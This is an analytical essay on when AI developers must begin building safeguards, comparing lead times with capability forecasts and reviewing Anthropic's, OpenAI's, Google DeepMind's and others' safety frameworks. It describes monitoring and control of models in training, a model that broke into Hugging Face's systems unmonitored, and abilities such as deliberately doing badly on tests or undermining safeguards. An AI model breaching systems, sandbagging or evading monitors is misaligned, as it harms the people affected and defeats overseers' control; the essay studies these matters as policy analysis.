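The pattern suggests waiting on safeguards that depend on the details of one model and starting early on those that will protect many models. Starting early on the wrong design may also cause less delay than it seems. If a company starts work in month 0 on a classifier that takes seven months to build, and wastes two months on the wrong design, it finishes in month 9, just inside the 9.1-month window. If it had waited until month 2.1 to be surer of the design, any mistake would have made it late.

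### Starting with the slowest parts

A developer can start now on the parts of a safeguard that take longest and those that would be useful against almost any threat, and leave the threat-specific parts until it knows more.

The classifier shows how much this can save. Of its seven months, three go on extending it to every product, contractor and partner company. Suppose the developer builds a common connection to all of them in advance, so that it can switch on any new classifier everywhere at once. The lead time falls to four months, and the slack becomes:

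- 9.1-month window: 9.1 − 4 = 5.1 months.
- 5.9-month window: 5.9 − 4 = 1.9 months.
- 4.4-month window: 4.4 − 4 = 0.4 months.

The developer can now wait until each threshold to decide what the next classifier should block. It still has almost no room for error in the shortest window, and it has to add every new product to the common connection. But the early work doesn't depend on guessing the threat correctly, and would also help find gaps in the safeguards already in use.

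Some security work is also worth starting early. The first draft of Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 standard mainly covers requirements that a company must plan years ahead, such as facilities, hardware purchases and the ability to vet and monitor staff. It leaves many other necessary controls to later drafts. Each action in Nevo's proposed national programme for SL5, published by the think tank IFP, would improve security even if nobody carried out the rest. Much of that work would therefore still be worthwhile if SL5 proved unnecessary or arrived late.

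Work on buildings has to start first. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years (25 months) to build. In the worked example, a data centre begun in month 0 would open more than five months after models had passed all three later thresholds. Its designers would have to choose walls, entrances and shielding for models much more capable than any that existed when construction began. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the default path, AI will probably reach the thresholds for automated research before any company reaches SL5.

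A developer that works in stages still has to decide when to commit to the expensive parts. It can apply the start rule again to the remaining work. If the early stages have cut the time needed to finish a 36-month facility to 20 months, the developer has to commit 20 months before the early end of its latest forecast. Until then it can change the design or stop, having spent only part of the money.

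### How London plans its flood defences

Flood planners have faced a similar problem for longer. The Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates across the river in east London, will eventually be too low for the rising sea, but nobody knows exactly when. The Environment Agency, the public body in charge of planning for this, uses "adaptive pathways", which set out several possible sequences of flood-defence works and the conditions for switching between them.

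The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) explains that the plan fixes how high the defences must be at each stage and changes only the dates, which become earlier if the sea rises faster. Near the mouth of the estuary, sea level rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year after 1990. For its ten-year review, the agency used the highest rate in the latest national projections, which corresponds to using the early end of a forecast for AI capabilities.

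That review moved the deadline for choosing the design of an upgraded or new barrier from 2050 to 2040, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The barrier still has to be working by 2070, and the agency wants the extra ten years for planning and approval. It also raised the time it allows for planning the defences downstream of the barrier from five years to between 10 and 15. The agency had been working on the plan for a decade and had still underestimated how long planning and approval would take.

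The agency is keeping all the design options open until 2040 because their costs and benefits differ less than it first thought. Until 2035 it will mostly maintain the existing defences and plan the upgrades, as the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes. It checks its indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten.

An AI developer would need to check far more often. Five years is a sixth of the 30 years between choosing a barrier and needing it, and the same fraction of a seven-month lead time is about five weeks. The developer would also have to recalculate its start dates after every major training run, because the sea rises gradually but a single new model can use up most of the time available to prepare.

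## What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic set a firm rule in 2023 for when safeguards must be ready. It now makes firm promises mainly about the safeguards it already has. It has never set a general rule for when work on a safeguard must begin, and it has dropped two earlier promises that would have pushed it to start sooner.

| Version of the policy | When safeguards must be ready | When work must begin |
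|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Security before training continues; deployment safeguards before anyone uses the model, including staff | No date, but Anthropic must define the tests for the next level before training a model at the current one |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Before training or deployment continues, unless interim measures give equal protection | Preparation speeds up when a model reaches a checkpoint; the promise about the next level's tests ends in March 2025 |
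| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | No fixed point for future safeguards; a promise to delay in certain competitive situations | Public target dates for chosen projects |

### The promises of 2023

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay new models whenever it could build them faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable part of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's call for such policies.

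Anthropic had to have the security safeguards ready first. If tests during training showed that a model was close to needing ASL-3, Anthropic had to stop training unless those safeguards were ready. If a model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights immediately, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

To give early warning, Anthropic aimed for the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. It repeated them after every fourfold increase in effective compute. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of triggering one test and its effective compute would grow fourfold before the next, leaving only a 1.5-fold margin (6/4). If effective compute grew ninefold a year, Anthropic would have had between 2.2 months (for a 1.5-fold margin) and 9.8 months (for a sixfold margin) to finish its safeguards.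 If it needed longer, it had to delay training.

Anthropic also meant to start preparing safeguards early. It was already working on the ASL-3 safeguards in September 2023 and thought they might become relevant within a year or two, which was about right. It published a rough guess at the ASL-4 safeguards, including buildings that met intelligence agencies' standards, so that it could "begin preparations as early as possible". It expected the security work to need new research and "multiple years of advance planning".

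To support these intentions, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define the tests for ASL-4 before training a model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic went further when it announced the policy, promising to write the ASL-4 safeguards as well before it reached ASL-3.

Writing a safeguard down early can decide whether it is ready on time. Suppose a classifier takes 11 months, of which the specification takes one, and the window is 12 months:

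- Specification finished when the window opens: the other ten months of work end two months early.
- Specification finished when the window closes: they end ten months late.

By version 2.2, Anthropic had dropped the financial promise. It still planned procedures and exercises for a pause, and it promised to warn people inside the company that one could happen. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a post that lists the financial promise among the commitments Anthropic removed without forthright public acknowledgement.

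### The dispute over ASL-4

Anthropic withdrew the promise about ASL-4 tests on March 31, 2025, in version 2.1. It said that capability thresholds do not come in neat levels, so a rule about defining the next level added unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved up to stronger safeguards. Less than two months after the withdrawal, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards.

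On the day Opus 4 came out, the news site Obsolete argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model and had not publicly defined ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed what the levels meant. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", the detailed tests that show a model is getting close to a threshold, and that the policy did not include them.

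Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic but was writing for himself, said it was false that ASL-4 was undefined. He pointed to two thresholds in the policy, CBRN-4 for weapons and AI R&D-4 for AI research. He wrote that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 for both before release and found that it did not need ASL-4.

Hubinger is right that Anthropic had described further thresholds and tested for them. But AI R&D-4 is a poor example, because it required only ASL-3 security. The next AI research threshold, AI R&D-5, was the one that required ASL-4 security. Version 2.2 contained almost nothing about the ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic wrote that ASL-4 security would protect against theft by states, and that it planned to add more information in a future update. The company had therefore not written the safeguards that its 2023 announcement promised.

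It is less clear that Anthropic broke its own policy. The version of the policy in force when Anthropic released Opus 4 no longer contained the promise, and changes to the policy needed the board's approval. But the promise applied to training, and the training of Opus 4 may have reached the relevant point before March 31. Anthropic could reply that it never established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so it did not yet have to keep the promise.

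The complaint that Anthropic acted quietly is partly right. Obsolete found that the company's main list of policy versions did not mention the withdrawal, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did, as did the policy's changelog.

The lack of a specification for the safeguards mattered more to Anthropic's preparation than the lack of tests. With better tests, Anthropic would have learned sooner that it needed ASL-4, but its engineers would still have had no specification to build from.

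### What became of the autonomy checkpoint

In 2023, a model could also trigger ASL-3 by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic planned to test this with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, such as adding a feature to widely used software. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

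In October 2024, Anthropic decided that these abilities did not require ASL-3 after all. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would lead to further tests and "accelerate our preparation of stronger safeguards". Of Anthropic's commitments, this came closest to tying the pace of preparation to its models' abilities.

In version 2.2, the "stronger safeguards" were mainly ASL-3 security. Anthropic also promised to publish an update on its progress around the time a model reached the checkpoint. After Anthropic activated ASL-3 security in May 2025, most of the safeguards the checkpoint was meant to speed up were already in place, and it did not require work on ASL-4.

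Version 3 dropped the checkpoint. In version 3.4, Anthropic mentions it only in the changelog and does not say whether a model ever reached it. In February, Anthropic suggested earlier thresholds for AI research, but it had not added any of them by July.

### AI research thresholds and interim measures

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two the following March:

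| Threshold | Ability | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level |
| AI R&D-5 | Cause a dramatic acceleration, such as two years of average progress in one | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |

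From May 2025, Anthropic already had the security that the first of these thresholds required. It had not specified the security required for the second, which it had once expected to take years to plan. Waiting for the first threshold before starting on ASL-4 would have been risky, because a model that can replace junior researchers would also speed up the work that leads to AI R&D-5. However, the policy did not require Anthropic to start earlier. The company promised to describe each threshold's safeguards "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it.

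By then, Anthropic no longer had to withdraw a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could instead approve interim measures. These had to give the same level of assurance and be quicker or simpler to put in place. For deployment, Anthropic suggested blocking some answers, switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects, or making its monitoring more sensitive. For security, it suggested keeping the model's weights on an isolated network used for nothing else.

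If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, if security was the problem, delete the weights. It also promised not to train any equally or more capable model until ASL-3 security was ready, which kept the earlier commitment to pause training but limited it to security.

Interim measures also take time to put in place. A company can probably block answers on one subject within days. An isolated network may take much longer. Anthropic's small prototype took about six months from the start of work, although a network that only stores weights would be simpler than one where people also work.

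Even the earlier versions had exceptions. In 2023, Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. By May 2025, the exception applied if any frontier developer had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, while acknowledging how dangerous AI had become and pressing the US government to act.

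### Version 3: plans, recommendations and a conditional promise

In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It hopes to promote the recommendations by example and by lobbying for them, but does not promise to follow them alone. In version 3.4, Anthropic lists four kinds of danger:

| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
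|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Show that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; study the threats and advise governments | Withstand well-funded teams, with security roughly at RAND SL4 |
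| Sabotage important work in which people rely on them | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | Show that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Complete ambitious security projects, monitor AI development closely, test alignment and safeguards, publish reports with outside review | Security roughly at SL4, controls that bind even the chief executive, and strong evidence that the models are not dangerous |

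The two columns are similar in the first row, where Anthropic already has the safeguards, and differ most in the last. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for a model that dramatically accelerated AI research. The current plan for such a model does not specify a security level, and Anthropic says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

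- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

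These promises do not cover a likely case. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to cross the threshold, and only one of the competitors has strong safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The first promise could soon matter, because Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But the company would need clear evidence that nobody else was close, and competitors can keep their most capable models private. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

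Anthropic has amended version 3 four times, most recently on July 8, 2026. In April it added that it would strongly consider pausing even where neither promise applied. It also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on changes to the policy, to request external reviews of its risk reports.

The July amendment clarified that steady AI progress does not count as a doubling of pace under the AI research threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. This makes some sense for planning safeguards, because a steady pace does not shorten the time available to prepare them. But if Anthropic waits until it observes a doubling, a 12-month window will already have shrunk to six months. The definition also lets the company act when it expects the pace to double, which is much more useful for safeguards that take longer than six months to prepare.

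### The roadmap, goal by goal

Anthropic now publishes its target dates for safeguards in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress. Anthropic can change the goals, but it says it will try not to make them easier simply because it failed to meet them.

By October 19, 2026, Anthropic had closed seven goals, counting the two security projects separately, and had five open:

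| Goal | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Met; Anthropic reported two under way on April 2 |
| Report on how its rules for keeping customers' data affect safety | April 1, 2026 | Met on March 29 |
| Plan and mock up work under extreme security | May 15, 2026, later September 30 | Mostly met by the second date, with little work on physical security |
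| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Met, according to an update on July 8 |
| Prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met |
| Systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Red-teaming that matches or beats the bug bounty | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |
| Proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies | December 15, 2026 | Open |
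| Automated investigations of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Central records of critical AI development, with AI looking for threats | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | Open |
| Broad security improvement | July 1, 2027 | Open; Anthropic enlarged it in October |

Anthropic met five of the seven closed goals, which is a fairly good record. It moved the date of one because it had assigned the staff more urgent security work. Its rules allow this kind of change.

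The goal involving Claude's constitution, a public document describing the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have, has the weakest result. Anthropic planned to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards against the constitution. It did so at first, but stopped checking routinely because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Anthropic also says it tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended, and it gives no reason.

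In July, Anthropic had already changed another part of this goal. It had promised to publish changes to the constitution within 90 days of making them internally. The 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text, which could be much later. Apart from this rule, the roadmap no longer has a dated goal for alignment, one of its four main areas.

Anthropic did not set a further public goal after the data report either. It started a major project to improve how it keeps data for certain future models, but decided that its internal processes would keep the work moving without a public deadline. The project may well succeed, but outsiders will have no date to judge it by.

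Most of the goals that Anthropic has met called for a report, a choice of projects or a prototype. Some of this work reached everyday use. For example, while building the prototype that checks outputs, Anthropic began digitally signing all the text its models process internally, and this has already caught one harmless fault. But the three goals that would put new safeguards into wide use, in attack investigations, internal monitoring and general security, are still open. The results so far are therefore weak evidence of how well the company can estimate those projects.

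The roadmap also sets all its deadlines by calendar date, and these dates do not move automatically if models improve faster than expected. Under the old policy, a safeguard was due as soon as a model required it.

### Early 2027 and July 2027

In a part of the roadmap dated February 22, 2026, Anthropic considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields including AI, energy, robotics and weapons development. Anthropic aims to complete the broad security improvement by July 1, 2027. If "early 2027" means January to March, the capability could arrive three to six months before the security work is due.

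The two dates are compatible. In February, Anthropic wrote that it expected to accomplish "most of the goals" by the time such systems arrived. Its examples included the ambitious security projects, red-teaming, automated investigations, central records and alignment checks, but not the broad security improvement. That goal was on the roadmap by May 5, when Anthropic moved staff to it from the mock-up. The July date appears in the October version, alongside a forecast still dated February.

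The gap could be smaller than it looks. "Plausible" is weaker than "likely", and in May Anthropic expected to make significant progress on the hardening within a few months, though not to finish it. But a developer that plans for the earliest date in its forecast would treat January 2027 as the deadline. The unfinished work also includes protection for the weights, which would come too late if added after a theft. Even meeting the July target might not bring the company up to SL4, the level it recommends to the industry for models that automate AI research.

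One of Anthropic's open goals could allow more time to prepare safeguards. Its existing proposals for governments focus on blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous systems. It plans to offer options by January 15, 2027 for controlling the pace of AI development directly, because automated research could improve AI faster than safety measures or governments can adapt. Anthropic writes that "speed itself could become an important risk factor".

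Halving the pace would double the time available to prepare every safeguard, including those that depend on construction or vetting. But the goal does not commit Anthropic to slow down or even to make a proposal, since the company can also meet it by explaining why it decided against one.

### The case for flexible goals

Anthropic believes public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. It credits its old policy with pushing it to build the ASL-3 safeguards, and it considers the burden of doing so reasonable. But it argues that one company may be unable to meet the requirements of later levels alone, that ambiguous test results make it hard to persuade others of the danger, and that the political climate in the United States is hostile to regulation. Anthropic could have kept its binding rule by making ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to satisfy, but it thought this would defeat the rule's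 purpose.

The company also worries that if it paused alone, less careful developers would be left in the lead. Strict rules can also distort its judgement, because if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would halt the company, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model falls just short.

Critics see the change as a retreat. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models, at least if someone else has released one first. He asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic says it cannot make.

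A year earlier, Obsolete had similarly asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that the company follows a defined process and is rigorous about changes. The article mentions no penalty for breaking the policy except damage to Anthropic's reputation. It also reports that a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company said in February 2024 that voluntary rules work only until companies get close to human-level AI, when competition overrides them. Anthropic's reasons for version 3 fit that prediction rather well.

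The disagreement depends partly on whether Anthropic would have carried out a long pause. If so, the old rule gave it a powerful reason to start early, because it would have lost a month of training for each month a security safeguard was late. Now, if it misses a roadmap goal, it has to admit this in its next risk report and suffers some embarrassment. But if the company would have abandoned the rule once a pause became expensive, the old incentive was weaker than it appeared. Anthropic dropped the rule before its models reached the levels where it expected the most trouble complying, which makes the second possibility more believable.

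Red-teaming shows that a flexible goal can produce a working safeguard ahead of time. The broad security improvement is a harder case because it involves many teams and outsiders will struggle to check it. Anthropic leaves some details out of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and will itself judge whether it has completed "a strong majority" of the items. Its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the full version.

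## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind, other developers and the law require

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has a general rule for when work on a safeguard must begin, set out in a single sentence of its Preparedness Framework of April 15, 2025. If a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", OpenAI will start work on the safeguards for that threshold, even before it formally decides that the model has crossed it. Google DeepMind has a similar rule. Most other developers' rules, and most of the law, cover only when safeguards must be ready.

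### OpenAI's deadlines

OpenAI designed its framework to prevent severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it opens a route with no precedent.

For High, OpenAI wants security controls while it develops the model and other safeguards before it deploys the model. The details vary by field:

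| Field | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required | Before external release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Before external release | For large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

OpenAI may also ask for a report on misalignment safeguards if a High model can carry out long tasks without human direction.

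At the Critical level, safeguards have to work during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In April 2025 the company had not decided what those safeguards would be. Its instruction for all three fields was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Outside its list of thresholds, OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. Without this requirement, OpenAI could resume development as soon as it had specified a safeguard, which is much quicker than building one. In the earlier example of a classifier that takes 11 months, the specification takes one of those months, so the model would go without the classifier for the other ten.

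As an exception to the deadlines, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. In ordinary cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation.

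### The self-improvement thresholds

A model reaches High in AI self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it is capable of "fully automated AI R&D". OpenAI gives two signs of this, and either is enough:

- A leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
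- A lagging indicator, an improvement of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, which would take four weeks.

If OpenAI waited for the lagging indicator, it would start preparing too late. At five times the old pace, a 12-month window lasts only about ten weeks, so it could close before OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the speed-up. The leading indicator is more useful for planning, but OpenAI would have to recognise a superhuman researcher, and tests of research judgement are still poor.

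OpenAI is trying to reach this threshold, so reaching it need not come as a surprise. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, includes "building an automated AI researcher" in the first of three main goals. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in October 2025 that OpenAI was aiming for a true automated researcher by March 2028. A secure facility that takes 36 months to complete would be ready by then only if work had started by March 2025.

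### How early OpenAI has to start

The rule about models that appear likely to cross a threshold applies to "covered" systems. These are mainly new or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards do not address. The rule therefore requires work to start when a particular model looks dangerous, which is usually after its training has begun.

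Suppose tests in month 0 suggest that a model in training will cross a threshold in month 2, and OpenAI plans to release it in month 7.

| Time needed to build the safeguard | High: needed at release | Critical: needed at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | On time | 5 months late |
| 11 months | 4 months late | 9 months late |

So the same trigger can work for a High safeguard but fail badly for a Critical one. A company that started preparing the Critical safeguard only when the rule required it would have to stop developing the model for those five or nine months.

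OpenAI made a stronger promise about AI self-improvement. It wrote that large investments in safety research, operations and security must be in place by the time it reaches Critical, so it must have made significant progress on them by the time it reaches High, the threshold just below Critical. It therefore has to start before High. Of everything in the frameworks, this promise is closest to the start rule worked out earlier.

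The word "significant" is too vague for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI is on schedule, because OpenAI gives no fraction, list of projects or date. If a secure facility takes 36 months and the window between High and Critical is 12 months, OpenAI needs to have done 24 months of the work, or two-thirds, when a model reaches High. If the window is six months, it needs to have done 30 months.

OpenAI also started some preparation immediately, for abilities it places in "research categories". These abilities, such as deliberately doing badly on tests or undermining safeguards, could cause or contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for a threshold. OpenAI promised to study how they could lead to harm and to develop better ways of measuring them. This work would shorten the later specification step, but the promise does not oblige anyone to build a safeguard.

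### Early starts in biology and cybersecurity

In June 2025 OpenAI described how it was preparing for High capability in biology while its models were still approaching the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the main steps as stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and additional security controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, on July 17, 2025, about a month after the announcement. Some of the work must have started well before June, since a month is too short for most of the safeguards whose dates are known.

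OpenAI started early, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. Its general practice since then has been to treat a model as having reached a new threshold when it cannot rule that out.

OpenAI gave a similar warning about cyberattacks. On December 10, 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported that OpenAI was working more with the rest of the industry on these threats, setting up an advisory council of experienced defenders, and privately testing Aardvark, a tool that finds security flaws for developers. OpenAI planned to use the council's advice in its tests and safeguards, and later extend the council's work to other dangerous capabilities.

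In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. About six months later, on August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. This is one of the few windows between thresholds that outsiders can measure from public dates, and it is shorter than the seven months that the example classifier takes with AI's help. Counting from the December warning, OpenAI had only eight months.

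OpenAI had known since at least April 2025 that it would need some Critical safeguards, but despite its early work, they were not fully in force when Astra arrived. On August 7 it was still putting stricter controls in place for its most capable models, including isolated test environments, limits on network access, stronger encryption of the weights and more monitoring. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

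### The promises of August 2026

On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework and would introduce alignment and security safeguards earlier in development. OpenAI said it was now applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training when it uses reinforcement learning on its most capable models. These techniques include rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour, and training models to be honest about what they have done and what they can do.

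The clearest change is that OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity. Classifiers check the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a small piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

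Under the April 2025 framework, a model rated High needed security controls during development, but most other safeguards weren't required until deployment. Now a model of roughly that level needs monitoring while it is still in training.

The new trigger would probably have covered the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, which 日本時事新聞 describes as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. A rule that starts at an existing model's level is less vulnerable to such underestimates than one that starts when staff judge a model to be close to Critical.

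OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. A company that starts monitoring models earlier has to use this extra computing power for longer, including on some models that will turn out to be harmless.

### Whether the rewritten framework is in force

OpenAI gave no date for the new framework. The April 2025 version appears to be still in force, since none of the company's later announcements up to mid-November replaced it:

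- On September 1, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it used the existing framework and linked to the announcement of the 2025 version.
- When OpenAI (2026) released the model as GPT-6 Astra later that month, its system card also applied the Preparedness Framework.
- On September 28, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify its practices for safety documentation in training.
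- The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 cover subjects such as monitoring, an updated specification of how its models should behave, and a system for stopping AI workloads, but they do not include a new framework.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, though it did not quite promise to. Sixteen months after the company published the framework, its own tests pointed to a Critical model, and it had not yet made that update. The entry for that threshold still required staff to halt until they had specified the safeguards.

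On a strict reading, that instruction required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until it had a Critical standard, but OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls. OpenAI could reply that those controls were the standard, or the beginning of one, and on September 1 it described the safeguards it considered necessary for Critical capabilities. That reply is reasonable, but it means OpenAI wrote the standard after the model had arrived. Anthropic similarly left its ASL-4 safeguards unwritten.

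### The three stages of November

The three-stage process in *Managing frontier AI risk* is the closest OpenAI has come to replacing the old deadlines. Each safety review between stages covers both the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence is insufficient.

OpenAI isolates models during research because it does not yet trust alignment techniques to prevent harm by themselves. Before employees can use a model for ordinary work, it must pass tests of its alignment and of how easy it is to monitor. Some of these tests replay records of real work by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see how the new model tends to behave. Before release, OpenAI does more safety testing and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

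OpenAI installs its classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same configuration for internal use as for the public. Anthropic's equivalent classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms for 11 months under a setting meant for internal use. If OpenAI applies its rule everywhere, a similar gap should be less likely and the extension step should be shorter.

These rules all set when safeguards must be ready. A review before each stage can stop a model whose safeguards are late, which gives managers a reason to start work on them in time, but it doesn't set a start date. A team that needs 11 months to build a classifier could learn at the review that it should have started the previous year.

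### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research, in the version of its Frontier Safety Framework from September 2025, distinguish acceleration from automation:

| Threshold | What the model does | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | About RAND SL3 |
| Automation | Can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a comparable cost | About RAND SL4 |

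The acceleration threshold has the same drawback as OpenAI's lagging indicator, because a model meets it only after progress has sped up. If the pace has doubled, Google has half the expected time to move from SL3 to SL4.

Google presents the security levels as recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that protecting one company's models achieves much less if others leave equally capable models exposed, and it has written that whether it adopts the levels itself may depend on what other developers do. Anthropic made a similar argument when it separated its own plans from its recommendations.

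Google's framework sets alert thresholds so that the company can prepare ahead. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google thought a later version could reach the critical level within a few months, so it decided to test more often and speed up work on the safeguards.

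This start rule has led to actual work, which most companies cannot show. It works only if the alert comes early enough. "A few months" could be enough to adapt an existing classifier, but not to build the example classifier, which takes seven or 11 months, and it is far too short to reach SL4. To set the alert at the right point, Google would need to know how long its safeguards take to prepare, and the framework does not require it to estimate that.

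The first version of the framework, from May 2024, also included a calendar target. Google aimed to have the whole framework working by early 2025, well before it expected the dangers to arrive. That target covered the tests and procedures, but not specific safeguards.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The frameworks these four companies published in 2025 set conditions for releasing a model, and some also set conditions for continuing to develop it. None gives a date or a distance from a threshold at which work on the next safeguards must begin.

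Meta's Frontier AI Framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but has no threshold for AI research. If a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, it stops development and restricts access to a small number of experts. If a model would significantly help bring about such a scenario, Meta does not release it until it has reduced the risk to a moderate level.

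xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, relies on test scores for the finished system. A deployed model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons, and should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. These figures measure how well the safeguards and training have worked. They do not show how close a model's underlying ability is to the next danger, so they give little warning that stronger safeguards will soon be necessary.

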